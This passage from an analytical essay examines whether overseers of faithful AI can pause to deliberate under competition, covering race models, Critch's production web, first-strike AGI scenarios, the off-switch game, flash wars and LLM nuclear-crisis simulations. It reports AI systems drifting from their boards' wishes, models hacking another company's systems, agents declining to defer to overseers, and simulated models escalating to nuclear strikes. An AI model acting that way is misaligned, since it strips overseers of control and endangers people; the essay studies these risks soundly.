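Another commenter on Christiano's 2021 essay took this difficulty further, arguing that in a strange enough situation, "what the operator intends" may have no definite meaning. The operator doesn't know what they intend, and the AI can't infer it with confidence. To find out, the operator has to deliberate, which decoupling was supposed to postpone.

In one of Wei Dai's examples, the fastest way to gain resources is to run huge numbers of computer processes that can suffer. A rival does this, perhaps because it knows others will be reluctant to copy it. Alice has never thought about whether a computer process can suffer, or how much its suffering would matter. If her AI follows the rival, it may do something she will come to regard as an atrocity. If it refuses, she may fall behind. If it asks her, she has to settle a hard question in moral philosophy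 quickly enough to keep up. Christiano said only that it was not clear to him whether a rival could block copying in this way.

The commenter expected such questions to multiply. Competitors try to surprise one another by acting in ways their opponents have no concepts for, and technology keeps giving people new choices about what they want. The commenter thought human operators would quickly be overwhelmed unless something placed strong limits on the competition.

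A cautious AI could reduce the number of hard questions by avoiding strange actions whenever a familiar one would do nearly as well. It could also ask Alice in advance about the dilemmas it expects. But when a strange action would be much more effective, someone has to decide whether caution is worth the lost effectiveness. Decoupling therefore works best when competition is slow and conventional, which is also when it is less needed.

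### Competition as a check on bad thinking

Complete decoupling might also be undesirable, because people would keep their full share of resources however badly they deliberated. Christiano gave three examples. Alice never gets round to thinking about what to do with her resources. Bob belongs to a community whose poor habits of reasoning lead it to insane conclusions. Charlie is careless, and over a long enough period will build a misaligned AI or drive himself mad. Normally all three would gradually lose out to more sensible people, but faithful AIs defending their holdings would prevent this.

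Christiano found this "a bit scary" but still favoured decoupling. He suggested that careful people could exercise some of the discipline themselves by noticing which of their choices would make them lose in open competition and asking whether they still endorsed them. Societies could keep the safer forms of competition, so that states might compete to be good places to live but not fight wars. Societies might also restrict people until they had shown a certain level of competence. He was especially inclined to restrict some of the binding commitments that AI would make possible, because people might use them to lock in a view they had not thought through.

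Wei Dai feared that deliberation may have got as far as it has only because of competition. On this account, modern standards of reasoning came out of the European Enlightenment and spread largely through conquest, or because other societies adopted them to avoid conquest or to match European living standards. Without that pressure, standards might drift at random, as fashions in clothing do. People also argue partly to show off their intelligence or loyalty, which helps them win status, allies and partners. Nobody knows what would happen to that motive if AIs took over the pursuit of resources.

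Christiano replied that he saw little evidence of widespread, permanent backsliding, and that violence and insecure property seemed to play a large part in many of the worst historical cases. Wei Dai admitted he had no direct evidence of permanent decline, but pointed to what looked like severe decline already under way in American political argument. They also disagreed about how much of the future's value people would lose through bad deliberation.

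History can't settle this, because no society has ever been safe from competition for long. The objection weakens the case for complete and permanent decoupling, but it is a much weaker argument for racing. A company in a competitive market may lose out by believing something false, whereas an overseer in a race to strike first can gain an advantage by not thinking at all.

### The long reflection

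The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill have proposed a far more ambitious version of the pause. Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020), as quoted in *What is existential security*, sets out a three-phase strategy for humanity. People would first reach existential security, "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". They would then enter the long reflection, a period for working out which futures are worth having, and only afterwards try to achieve humanity's potential. Ord suggested that the reflection might take centuries or more, and MacAskill has mentioned a million years.

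Without rivals, waiting even for such long periods could lose little. Christiano estimated in passing that each year's delay in settling space would lose about a billionth of the value of the future. At that rate, a million-year delay would lose about 0.1%. But the decisions at stake could be very important. *For A Deep Reflection* (2026), a defence of the idea, argues that biology and scarce resources limit our options today, whereas future people will face far more important choices.

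The economist Robin Hanson attacked the proposal in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* (2021). He argued that irreversible change comes from many small local choices as well as from a few dramatic decisions. These small choices are correlated, and within a few decades they add up to changes that would be extremely hard to reverse. Preventing that for centuries would take much tighter global control than preventing nuclear war, and he thought such control would amount to "world government". People would get used to a static society and might come to think it ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group could prolong it forever. The pause itself would then be an irreversible choice that nobody had properly thought through, which is what it was meant to prevent.

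Felix Stocker, whom Hanson quotes, questioned the order of the phases, because reaching existential security might require momentous decisions such as creating a global government. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry *Long reflection* makes a similar point about space settlement and cognitive enhancement. People might have to make such decisions to become safe enough to reflect, even though the reflection was supposed to inform those decisions. Stocker also doubted that people could solve moral philosophy in a vacuum.

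In 2026 Ord answered Hanson in the comments under Wei Dai's essay *The Long (Self-)Correction*. He said that he and MacAskill wanted to delay only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading through the galaxy, until people could establish that the risk was low or unavoidable. They had not proposed banning all new technology or all change. Ord also wanted the reflection to have no formal structure and to continue the messy process by which philosophy, politics and religion have produced great moral progress over the past three thousand years.

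This deals with the most extreme version of Hanson's objection, but somebody would still have to stop every government and company from taking the radical steps. In *The Precipice*, Ord hoped that a bare minimum of binding international rules would be enough. Hanson's point about gradual change also still applies, because a society could avoid every step on Ord's list and yet drift into a state it could not reverse. Part of the disagreement may concern values, as a commenter argued in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*. Hanson has no strong wish to steer the distant future towards what people value now, so he has less reason to make sacrifices for the attempt.

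Wei Dai's essay makes a different criticism, which also applies to decoupling. Both proposals treat time as the main thing people lack. Wei Dai thinks people are bad at philosophy and long-range strategy, do not realise how bad they are, care a great deal about status, and are easy to manipulate, and so "can't safely serve as builders, overseers, or alignment targets for powerful AIs". More time would help only if people used it to correct these flaws, which might take a very long time and might fail.

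Ord largely agreed, and regarded the correction as part of the reflection. He and Wei Dai differed mainly over the order. Ord would deal with the current dangers first and then reflect. Wei Dai doubts that humanity can be secure until the correction is largely finished, because flawed people could derail the process or end it early out of overconfidence. A commenter added that the result of reflection may depend on the path it takes. For example, someone who reads Western philosophy before Eastern philosophy may understand Eastern philosophy in Western terms. If so, protecting people's deliberation from competition would not guarantee that they reached the right answer, or that they would reach the same answer if they deliberated again.

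Ord described his plan from the point of view of humanity as a whole, as if it were a single agent, but rival overseers would each have to trust or compel the others to wait. He also said in his 2026 comments that the long reflection was meant to come before superintelligence, so that people could develop narrower and safer tools in the meantime. If several overseers already have superintelligent AI, they have missed that opportunity. They could still pause their use of it, but the first to stop may be at a disadvantage.

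## Whether competition punishes those who pause

How much overseers lose by stopping to think depends on the kind of competition. An overseer who falls a little behind in a growing economy loses a small part of their share each year and has time to notice, but one who delays by a few weeks in a contest for a single prize could lose everything.

### The production web

In 2021 the AI researcher Andrew Critch described a gradual kind of loss in a story he called the production web. Software that can run a company goes on sale. Firms that adopt it negotiate faster and close more deals, and the others go out of business. The automated firms trade more and more with one another, and some use robots to build almost anything, until together they can operate without outside input. For a while people enjoy very cheap goods, though neither company boards nor regulators can tell whether the firms are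 serving humanity or merely appeasing it. By the time everyone agrees something is wrong, people depend on the firms too heavily to stop them. The firms keep using up farmland, oxygen and drinking water until humans can no longer survive.

In other versions, engineering becomes automatic before management does, or the banks automate fast enough to keep up. These versions end the same way because, Critch argued, the pressure to produce would lead there whoever took each step. He estimated at least a 10% chance that rival cultures would this century gradually give up control of their technology until it killed everyone, and at most about a 3% chance that a single power would take over the world.

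Christiano did not see how this could happen if the AI systems were faithful. He argued that a firm with faithful AI would also automate, trade and grow as fast as it could, but would then use the proceeds as its shareholders wished, which would include keeping the air breathable. If the shareholders suffocate, that is an ordinary alignment failure. Critch answered that the owners cause the decline themselves. Each board fears falling behind, so it tells its automated chief executive to check in less often, while wishing that other boards would stop doing so. Christiano still thought that a system is misaligned if it drifts away from its owners' wishes whenever they stop checking.

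If Christiano is right about that, the production web threatens overseers who have corrigible AI only if they must keep sacrificing things they value to stay in business. He and Critch therefore argued about how much overseers would have to sacrifice.

### The cost of saving less

Christiano thought the penalty for pausing would be very small. Suppose people save 99% of their income on average, but one person saves only 95% and spends the rest on human safety and comfort. Christiano estimated that this person's share of the economy will have fallen by about half by the time the economy has grown 10,000-fold.

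He gave no formula, and the answer depends on what the percentages mean. Suppose they are shares of income reinvested, and everyone earns the same rate of return. Each person's wealth then grows at a rate proportional to their saving rate. If *s* is the person's saving rate, *S* is the average and the economy grows by a factor of *G*, the fraction of their original share that they keep is

*G*^(*s*/*S* − 1)

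With *G* = 10,000, *s* = 0.95 and *S* = 0.99, this comes to 0.69, so the share falls by about 31%. If people instead save those percentages of everything they own each time the economy doubles, the share falls by about 42%, which is closer to Christiano's figure.

The loss is slow on either reading. Growing 10,000-fold takes about 13 doublings, and under the first model the person still ends up nearly 7,000 times richer than they began. Christiano added that taxes typically transfer much more than this from high savers to low savers, and that losses from war are larger still.

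Under the formula, people who save much less than average lose most of their share. Someone who reinvests half their income keeps about 1% of their original share, and someone who reinvests nothing keeps 0.01%. A principal can therefore reflect for years without losing much of their share if their AI keeps investing in the meantime, but not if they halt their AI while everyone else's keeps growing.

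Critch agreed that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early years, when several powers are rising at once. In his example, two cultures, A and B, both want to preserve human values. A subculture that cares more about efficient business develops within A. The change is too subtle to make the leaders of A and B negotiate, but it makes A more productive. No single step brings a large advantage, but the advantages add up until A can threaten B. By then A's leaders have little power over the subculture, and B allows a similar one to grow in order to keep up.

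Christiano asked why the subculture would win, since people who care about human flourishing can invest for influence too. Critch suggested that B's easiest way to gain influence might be to copy A's efficient firms or buy into them, and that groups with simple, shared aims might find it easier to cooperate. Christiano doubted this because competition would tend to eliminate that kind of cooperation. For example, an American manufacturer that gave its methods to Chinese competitors would do worse than one that charged for them.

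Critch never gave a convincing example of such cooperation, but part of his argument doesn't depend on one. The savings arithmetic assumes that everyone keeps what they own. If A can use a small economic lead to threaten B, B has to respond, however slowly its share would have shrunk in peacetime.

### Attacking first

Herd's scenario in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* drops the assumption of secure property. Many people have an AGI that follows orders and can improve itself. One owner orders theirs to hide, build self-copying factories, and keep improving until it can defeat everyone else. If hiding among ordinary factories is too risky, it can build underground or far from Earth. The other owners may all prefer peace, but none can be sure that nobody has given such an order. Herd thinks attackers have the advantage, since setting off explosions is easier than stopping them, and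 that the most vicious owner would win permanently.

The first group with AGI could prevent this by stopping anyone else from building it. Herd expected this to mean sabotaging rival projects through their software and then monitoring the world for new ones. He initially thought the people in charge might not dare, and that an attempt could fail or lead to nuclear war. Two days later, after discussing the essay with readers, he thought the first groups would probably try it anyway. If so, fear of a later first strike would push them into an irreversible choice before their rivals had AGI.

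Herd quotes Eli Tyre on when such a pre-emptive move would be necessary. Either attackers or whoever has the more intelligent AI must have the upper hand, and the decisive weapons must be cheap or possible to develop quietly. Tyre finds these assumptions very reasonable. But if rivals could detect the preparations or still retaliate after an attack, striking first would be much less attractive. Herd points to the nuclear standoff, which humanity has survived so far, though with only nine nuclear-armed states.

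### A race between teams

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race that involves no attack, in which teams try to build a very powerful AI first and can go faster by taking fewer precautions.

Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random from between 0 and µ, with every value equally likely, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − *e* if a rival's AI works. The number *e* measures enmity. Teams don't care who wins when *e* is 0, and they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster when *e* is 1. When µ is high, capability affects who wins much more than skimping on safety does.

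Suppose first that nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own. If a team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of losing to an equally careful rival is worth *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/µ. The cost is ε/*n*, because the team would have won anyway with probability 1/*n* and is now slightly more likely to cause a disaster when it does. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

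*se*/µ = 1/*n*, so *s* = µ/(*en*)

If this comes to more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. Otherwise, doubling the number of teams halves the care they take.

If each team knows only its own capability, *x*, it chooses *s* = *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1). If all capabilities are public, the leading team's safety is Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. Both values are again capped at 1. For µ = 2 and *e* = 1, the formulas give the following chances of disaster.

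| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Knowing more makes the race more dangerous here, because a team that knows it is weak has a reason to gamble, as does a leader who can see a rival close behind. Teams that know nothing about capability act as if they were average. When enmity is lower, though, making every team's capability public can be safer than letting each team know only its own. With two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, the risk is 42% when capabilities are public and 56% when each team knows only its own.

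Adding teams usually increases the risk but can lower it when skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own capability. With µ = 10 and *e* = 1, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with two teams and 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks and the best of five teams is rarely weak.

Reducing enmity always helps. If *e* falls from 1 to 0.5, the 60% in the table becomes 20%. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommended building trust, sharing technology and merging projects. They noted that teams could also keep their capabilities secret, but that this might make it harder to build trust and reach agreements.

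The same mathematics can describe overseers with faithful AI if *s* is the care they take over an irreversible choice and a disaster is a choice that everyone comes to regret. But the model assumes that teams know how much risk they are taking. Overseers who have not reflected may not know how much reflection would change their minds, so they may take even less care than the model predicts.

### The race for space

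Space could be the largest prize. Christiano estimated that a year's delay in settling it would lose only a billionth of the future's value, but that estimate was for humanity as a whole. An overseer who waits while a rival launches probes could lose everything within reach to that rival.

In a 2025 talk called *Can goodness compete?*, the writer Joe Carlsmith asked what could still go wrong if AI reliably served its owners' values. One danger he discussed is a race to colonise the universe in which everyone uses up enormous resources to go faster, although all would prefer to go slower. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about this, because everyone would gain from an agreement to slow down and better technology may make agreements easier to keep.

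He is more worried that some values are better suited to winning. His extreme example is a "locust", which wants only to consume resources as fast as possible. When it reaches a galaxy, it burns all of it to reach the next one 1% sooner. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for some purpose, even for making paperclips, would think this absurd. But nobody can prevent the waste by negotiating with the locust, because that waste is its goal.

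Few governments or companies resemble locusts, so a milder case on Carlsmith's list is closer to the problem of rival overseers. In this case, less reflective or less cautious agents may have an advantage even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. In Wei Dai's example of the computer processes that can suffer, the rival might never have thought about the suffering. Unlike a locust, this rival could benefit from an agreement to slow down, but they would have to do some reflecting to find that out.

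Carlsmith proposes constraining competition. People might forbid creating locust-like agents, or limit space settlement, population growth and military power. He finds this frightening, and compares it to the myth of Cronus, who ate his children so that none could overthrow him. The controls could turn into totalitarian rule or end growth and learning. He also thinks a world of unrestrained competition might retain some value, since the winners would have to be intelligent and intelligence may bring consciousness. But he concludes that the best futures would probably need a good deal of constraint.

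One commenter thought Carlsmith had overstated the danger from locusts. The commenter gave about an 80% chance that space warfare favours defenders, so that leaving locusts entirely alone would lose only about 20% of the future's value on average. Carlsmith had said in the talk that he was surprised by how confidently people make such claims about space warfare. But the same commenter agreed that a race to launch probes could disadvantage people who want to reflect. A strong defence could make that problem worse, because if nobody can dislodge whoever arrives first, latecomers can never recover what they lost by waiting.

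### Whether a few powers could call a halt

Carl Shulman, who co-wrote the 2013 race model, was more hopeful in a 2021 reply to Critch. He pointed out that power is highly concentrated. By his figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan accounted for more than $40 trillion of a world economy of over $130 trillion, and China for more than $14 trillion. The AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. These powers had regulated companies and invaded small countries for reasons much less serious than human extinction, and they had avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons.

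Faithful AI would make the governments better informed. Shulman expected superintelligent advisers to tell each government that unrestrained competition was likely to kill its leaders along with everyone else. The governments could then force a slowdown. They would be few enough to strike a bargain, and strong enough to give up a lot and still stay ahead of smaller actors. At home, their AI could help them stop any company that tried to overthrow them.

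Shulman acknowledged that the United States and China might still knowingly take enormous risks, though he thought it unlikely. He also said that the balance could change if AI let small firms and countries match the great powers before anyone could prevent it. Herd fears a world like this, in which the number of players keeps growing.

His argument works better against extinction than against hasty choices. A leader who hears that a policy will probably kill them has an excellent reason to stop, but one who hears that they might regret it after ten years of moral philosophy may take the risk, especially if a rival is about to act. An honest adviser could explain what reflection might reveal, but couldn't make the leader care about it.

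### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support international work on ways to deliberately slow AI development. They wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the same problem.

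That summer, OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks after its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, and Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents of its own. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*, observed that the companies seemed to be competing to look more careful than each other, while trying not to slow down so much that they lost customers.

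On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. No incident had prompted the delay. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argued that developers needed to "slow down enough to navigate [the most dangerous stretch of AI development] safely". Amodei wanted the time mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the files that a thief would need to copy it. He said he would extend the delay if progress by January was not good enough. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reported that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to alignment and related projects.

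He called six weeks "very substantial", because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, wrote in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the group's model suggests the delay will push back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. He thinks this is a slight underestimate. The figures differ because six weeks is the delay before the next model starts training, and research continues in the meantime.

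Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help improve later ones. Lifland estimates that if the company kept this up while AI was taking over AI research, it would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, also ran the group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Even a 60-day wait, which Amodei wants the law to require, would delay it by only about four months. Researchers would meanwhile keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compared the 14-day promise to a driver lost in fog near the Grand Canyon slowing from 90 km/h to 85.

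These estimates suggest that Anthropic could pause without serious harm to itself partly because the pause achieved so little. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But the shares had been trading for less than two weeks, and one day's price is weak evidence of whether customers will eventually leave for a faster rival.

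Amodei believes that competition can also reward caution. He says that many recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such conversations, other companies become much more interested in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that being in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

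In the race model, a leader with a larger lead can also take more care. This could explain why Anthropic was calling for a slowdown while it was winning, a fact Karpf (2026) had already remarked on in September in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) quotes analysts with a more cynical explanation, who suspected that the company wanted to freeze the competition in its own favour.

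That also limits what a company can do alone. A commenter on StanislavKrym's (2026) post, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, defended Amodei's refusal to stop altogether. If a company thinks things will go well 80% of the time if it gets there first, but only 60% if a rival does, then dropping out makes the world less safe. But every company in the race can believe this about itself.

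Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months in most cases. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, far more than any American company or even the whole country could take without being overtaken. He wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would want American companies to resume, but as slowly as they could without losing.

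## When events move faster than people can deliberate

Even Anthropic's 14-day wait would leave its board time to meet. Overseers whose AI systems negotiate, trade or fight for them may get only minutes. They can lose time to deliberate without any AI disobeying an order. The AI can first check in less often, then its overseers can authorise whole classes of action in advance, and finally they can commit it to respond automatically to certain events.

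### The automated chief executive

Christiano asked why a faithful automated chief executive in Critch's production web would not explain to its board that things were going wrong. Critch answered that at first it would. The AI and the board meet regularly, and the board's comments keep the AI's decisions close to what the board wants. Later the board, afraid of falling behind its rivals, tells the AI to act without these meetings. The AI may warn that its decisions will then match the board's wishes less closely, but the board tells it to go ahead anyway.

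Critch called this chief executive highly aligned because it is following an order to go faster. He sees alignment as a matter of degree, and pointed out that 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is nowhere near 1. Suppose there is a 0.9999 chance that the board would endorse any given decision. If the board meets after every 1,000 decisions, it has a 10% chance of finding at least one it would have rejected. If it meets after every 10,000, the chance is 63%. Over a million decisions, it can expect to find about 100 that it would have rejected. A company can survive 100 bad purchases, but a single irreversible mistake might matter more than all of them.

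Christiano described an AI that drifts from its board's wishes between meetings as "a paradigm example of being misaligned" and a central case of what alignment research is meant to prevent.

A commenter suggested that Christiano and Critch disagreed about how hard the check-ins are. If a small team could do one in a couple of days, the AI is only slightly off course, and skipping the check is a business decision. If a check-in takes a large part of the effort that went into training the system, it was never reliable. The commenter guessed that Christiano expected check-ins to become much harder as AI improved, while Critch expected them to stay fairly easy but take more time than overseers could spare.

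It also matters whether the board's wishes are settled before the meeting. If they are, a good AI can predict them, and Christiano is right that serious drift means the AI is faulty. But if the directors would have needed a week of argument to form a view, there is nothing yet to predict. If they order the AI to act without that meeting, it may work perfectly, but the directors will not have formed a view of their own.

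Time pressure may also lead military commanders to defer more and more to machines, according to the University of Pennsylvania's Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law. The Center adds that human involvement may only delay escalation unless there is some way to halt the AI systems on every side. It compares the danger to the "flash crash" of May 2010, when American share prices plunged within minutes and unexpected behaviour by trading algorithms made the fall worse. Wars have no equivalent of a stock exchange that can suspend trading for everyone at once.

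A government may even choose to give up its last chance to intervene, because an automatic response can deter an attacker who doubts that a human would retaliate. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites experiments suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because they leave people less control.

### Waiting for approval when a rival may act

The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, models an AI that is unsure whether its human overseer would like the result of some action. It can act, switch itself off, or wait for the human to approve or stop the action. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Acting is worth 2 on average and switching off is worth 0. The AI therefore waits if the human always judges correctly, because the human will stop the action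 when it would be harmful, which makes waiting worth 6 on average.

Human error makes waiting less attractive. Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026), in *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, worked out when an AI will still wait if its estimate of the action's value follows a bell curve with mean µ and standard deviation σ. If β measures how erratic the human's choices are, the AI waits when

|µ| ≤ σ²/(2β)

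An AI that is very unsure defers readily. One that is confident, or thinks its overseer unreliable, does not.

The paper then adds a rival. Two nations each have an AI system that detects a threat to the world's undersea cables, and each system can act at once, wait for its own government, or switch off. Each cell of the payoff table lists the first system's payoff first.

| | System 2 acts | System 2 waits | System 2 is off |
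|---|---|---|---|
| **System 1 acts** | 3, 3 | 4, 2 | 4, 0 |
| **System 1 waits** | 2, 4 | 6, 6 | 5, 0 |
| **System 1 is off** | 0, 4 | 0, 5 | 0, 0 |

If system 2 is off, system 1 gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it defers to its government. It also waits if it expects system 2 to wait. But if it expects system 2 to act, it gets 3 by acting and only 2 by waiting. If system 2 acts with probability *p* and otherwise waits, system 1's expected payoff is 4 − *p* from acting and 6 − 4*p* from waiting, so it waits only if *p* is below two thirds. This is an assurance game like the one between reflecting and rushing, with one equilibrium in which both systems wait and another in which both act.

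These payoffs are an illustration, and the proofs in the paper cover a different situation, in which the two agents share one human overseer and receive the same payoff, though they may disagree about what it will be. Agrawal and colleagues show that if the value of both actions together is the sum of their separate values, agents that defer when alone will also defer together. Small departures from that sum can break the result, even though the agents receive the same payoff. With σ and β both equal to 1, an agent that expects its action to be worth 0.4 will wait, because the limit is 0.5. If doing both actions brings a bonus of 0.15, its own action is worth 0.55 once the other agent has acted, and it no longer waits.

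The agents in this game wait only because they expect to gain from it. An AI that put shutdown and approval above everything else, as Herd suggested, would keep waiting no matter what a rival did. But its principal would face the same payoffs as before and could order it to stop waiting.

### What an hour of thought is worth

The expected benefit of a review is the chance that it will find a mistake, multiplied by the value of the correction. The principal has to compare this with the expected loss from waiting, which is the chance that the rival will act first, multiplied by the harm that would result.

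Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a government's AI proposes to disable a rival's satellites. There is a 10% chance that the plan contains a mistake that would do 200 units of harm, and an hour's review has an even chance of finding it. The review therefore has a 5% chance of catching a mistake, which prevents 10 units of harm on average. If the rival acts first, the government suffers 300 units of harm. Waiting is better only if the chance of the rival acting first during that hour is below 10/300, or about 3.3%.

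The government could also choose a shorter or longer review. Suppose each further hour of review again gives an even chance of finding the mistake if it is there. The best length then depends on how likely the rival is to act.

| Chance per hour that the rival acts first | Best length of review |
|---|---|
| 1% | 2 hours 12 minutes |
| 2% | 1 hour 12 minutes |
| 4% | 12 minutes |
| 8% | None |

Each doubling of the danger shortens the review by an hour, until even a minute of thought does more harm than good. The danger also depends on what the rival expects. A rival that learns the government now decides in only 12 minutes has a reason to shorten its own review, which puts the government in even more danger.

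AI can help by making the review faster. If the review goes twice as fast and the rival is twice as likely to act in any given hour, the government spends half as long on the review and is just as likely to find the mistake. Its chance of finding the mistake falls only if events speed up more than the review does.

### Flash wars

Critch's 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, which also contains the production web story, describes a much faster disaster called the Flash War. Two countries each build AI to watch the other's weapons. In one version, both countries set their systems to retaliate automatically with full force. In another, people watch the screens under public orders to do the same. One country's system malfunctions, and in both versions everyone dies. The people make little difference because their governments have already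 decided how they will respond.

Critch observed that slow wars give peacemakers more chances to step in. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Paul Scharre, who writes about autonomous weapons, asked how anyone could end a war "that's happening at superhuman speeds". He said nobody had a good answer.

Shulman had argued that faithful advisers would warn governments away from such disasters. A commenter replied by describing a Flash War in which the advisers are honest but less competent than everyone thinks. The leaders hand most military decisions to AI systems because they believe the systems are extremely competent. The systems make hair-trigger commitments, tell the leaders about them, and persuade them in good faith that this strategy is best and will not lead to catastrophe. When something triggers the commitments, the fighting moves too fast for the leaders to intervene, or they decide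 that their best hope is to let the AI continue. The leaders and their AI systems think they are doing the right thing at every step.

Shulman found it implausible that leaders would need or choose to delegate so completely and irreversibly to such incompetent systems. He expected any AI powerful enough for governments to let it launch nuclear weapons "to not be awful at forecasting that risk". Bargaining might still break down and lead to mutual destruction, but on average this should not surprise the leaders, because the AI would have given them a realistic estimate of the chances.

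The commenter was less sure. Leaders might see that their AI beat them at many other things and wrongly conclude that it must be better at this too. Competition could also make them deploy it before testing it properly, and governments have trusted overconfident military bureaucracies before. The commenter added that if leaders did judge their systems' competence correctly, it might be only because researchers had already done a lot of work on how AI systems cooperate.

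Shulman's reply assumes that AI will be about as good at predicting wars as at fighting them, which could easily be wrong. Developers can test an AI's code on any number of problems with known answers, but there have been few crises between nuclear powers on which to test its forecasts. Even an accurate forecast might not be enough, because a leader who hears that a hair-trigger commitment carries a 2% risk of war may accept that risk if going without the commitment looks riskier.

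### Language models in simulated crises

Payne tested how current models behave in a nuclear crisis by having GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival states. They played 21 games, totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both players assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. They chose the action from 30 descriptions ranging from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored these from −95 to 1,000 but did not show the models the scores.

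Twelve of the games had a deadline. In games without one, GPT-5.2's highest action had a median score of 175, which corresponds to nuclear posturing. With a deadline, the median was 900, above the threshold for threatening a strategic nuclear strike. GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold for using tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games without a deadline and in all games with one. Claude's median stayed at about 850 either way. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing.

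In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 wrote that time pressure might bias it towards worst-case interpretations. Six turns later in the same scenario, against the same opponent, it still chose an expanded nuclear campaign. The simulation sometimes made actions more extreme to represent accidents, and it turned this choice into all-out nuclear war.

The forecasts bear on Shulman's argument because knowing how an opponent usually behaved did not help the models predict what it would do when time ran out. In games without a deadline, Claude's forecasts of its opponents' actions were off by an average of only 85 points. But in two games with deadlines, Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of bluffing just before GPT-5.2 destroyed it.

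The deadlines were part of the scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate their effect from the effects of other details. The deadlines also did not give the models less time to think. They only marked the last chance to win, which is only one of the pressures a real leader would face. The games included no people who could overrule the models, and newer models have since replaced all three.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for advice instead of having them play. Experts in international relations wrote 151 scenarios, and the researchers varied the wording and the country making the decision. They put every question to each model five times, for about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2% of answers, but recommended threatening to use them in 8%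 to 22%, depending on the model. When the researchers added sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the option of a strategic nuclear strike, the combined rate of recommending nuclear use or threats rose significantly for three of the eight models, by between 4 and 8 percentage points.

The advice often changed, which is the more worrying result for a leader in a hurry. All five answers agreed on only 43% of the escalation questions, and on 24% of them the same model gave both nuclear and non-nuclear answers. A leader who had to act on the first answer would not have time to ask again and discover this.

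The benchmark has no human answers for comparison, so it can't show whether the models are more reckless or less consistent than human advisers. It also left out options such as asking for more information, consulting allies or signalling privately, all of which give leaders more time. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) points out that leaders in a crisis often need to slow a problem down until people are calmer, and models that had to pick from the benchmark's list had no direct way to recommend that.

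### A century in a decade

Events may also speed up outside a crisis. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI is likely to produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. They estimate that AI research effort is growing at least 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. They calculate that a century of progress in a decade would require total research effort to grow about 600-fold over the decade, or to roughly double every year. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold a year once it has matched human effort. Slow experiments and scarce equipment would hold some fields back, but they still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not.

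In one thought experiment, everything that happened between 1925 and 2025 takes place in the ten years after 1925, and the Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and "filled with far more risks".

MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that events would speed up but human thinking would not. If everything sped up tenfold, including human thinking, history would take the same course. In a second version of the thought experiment, technology advances at its historical pace but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

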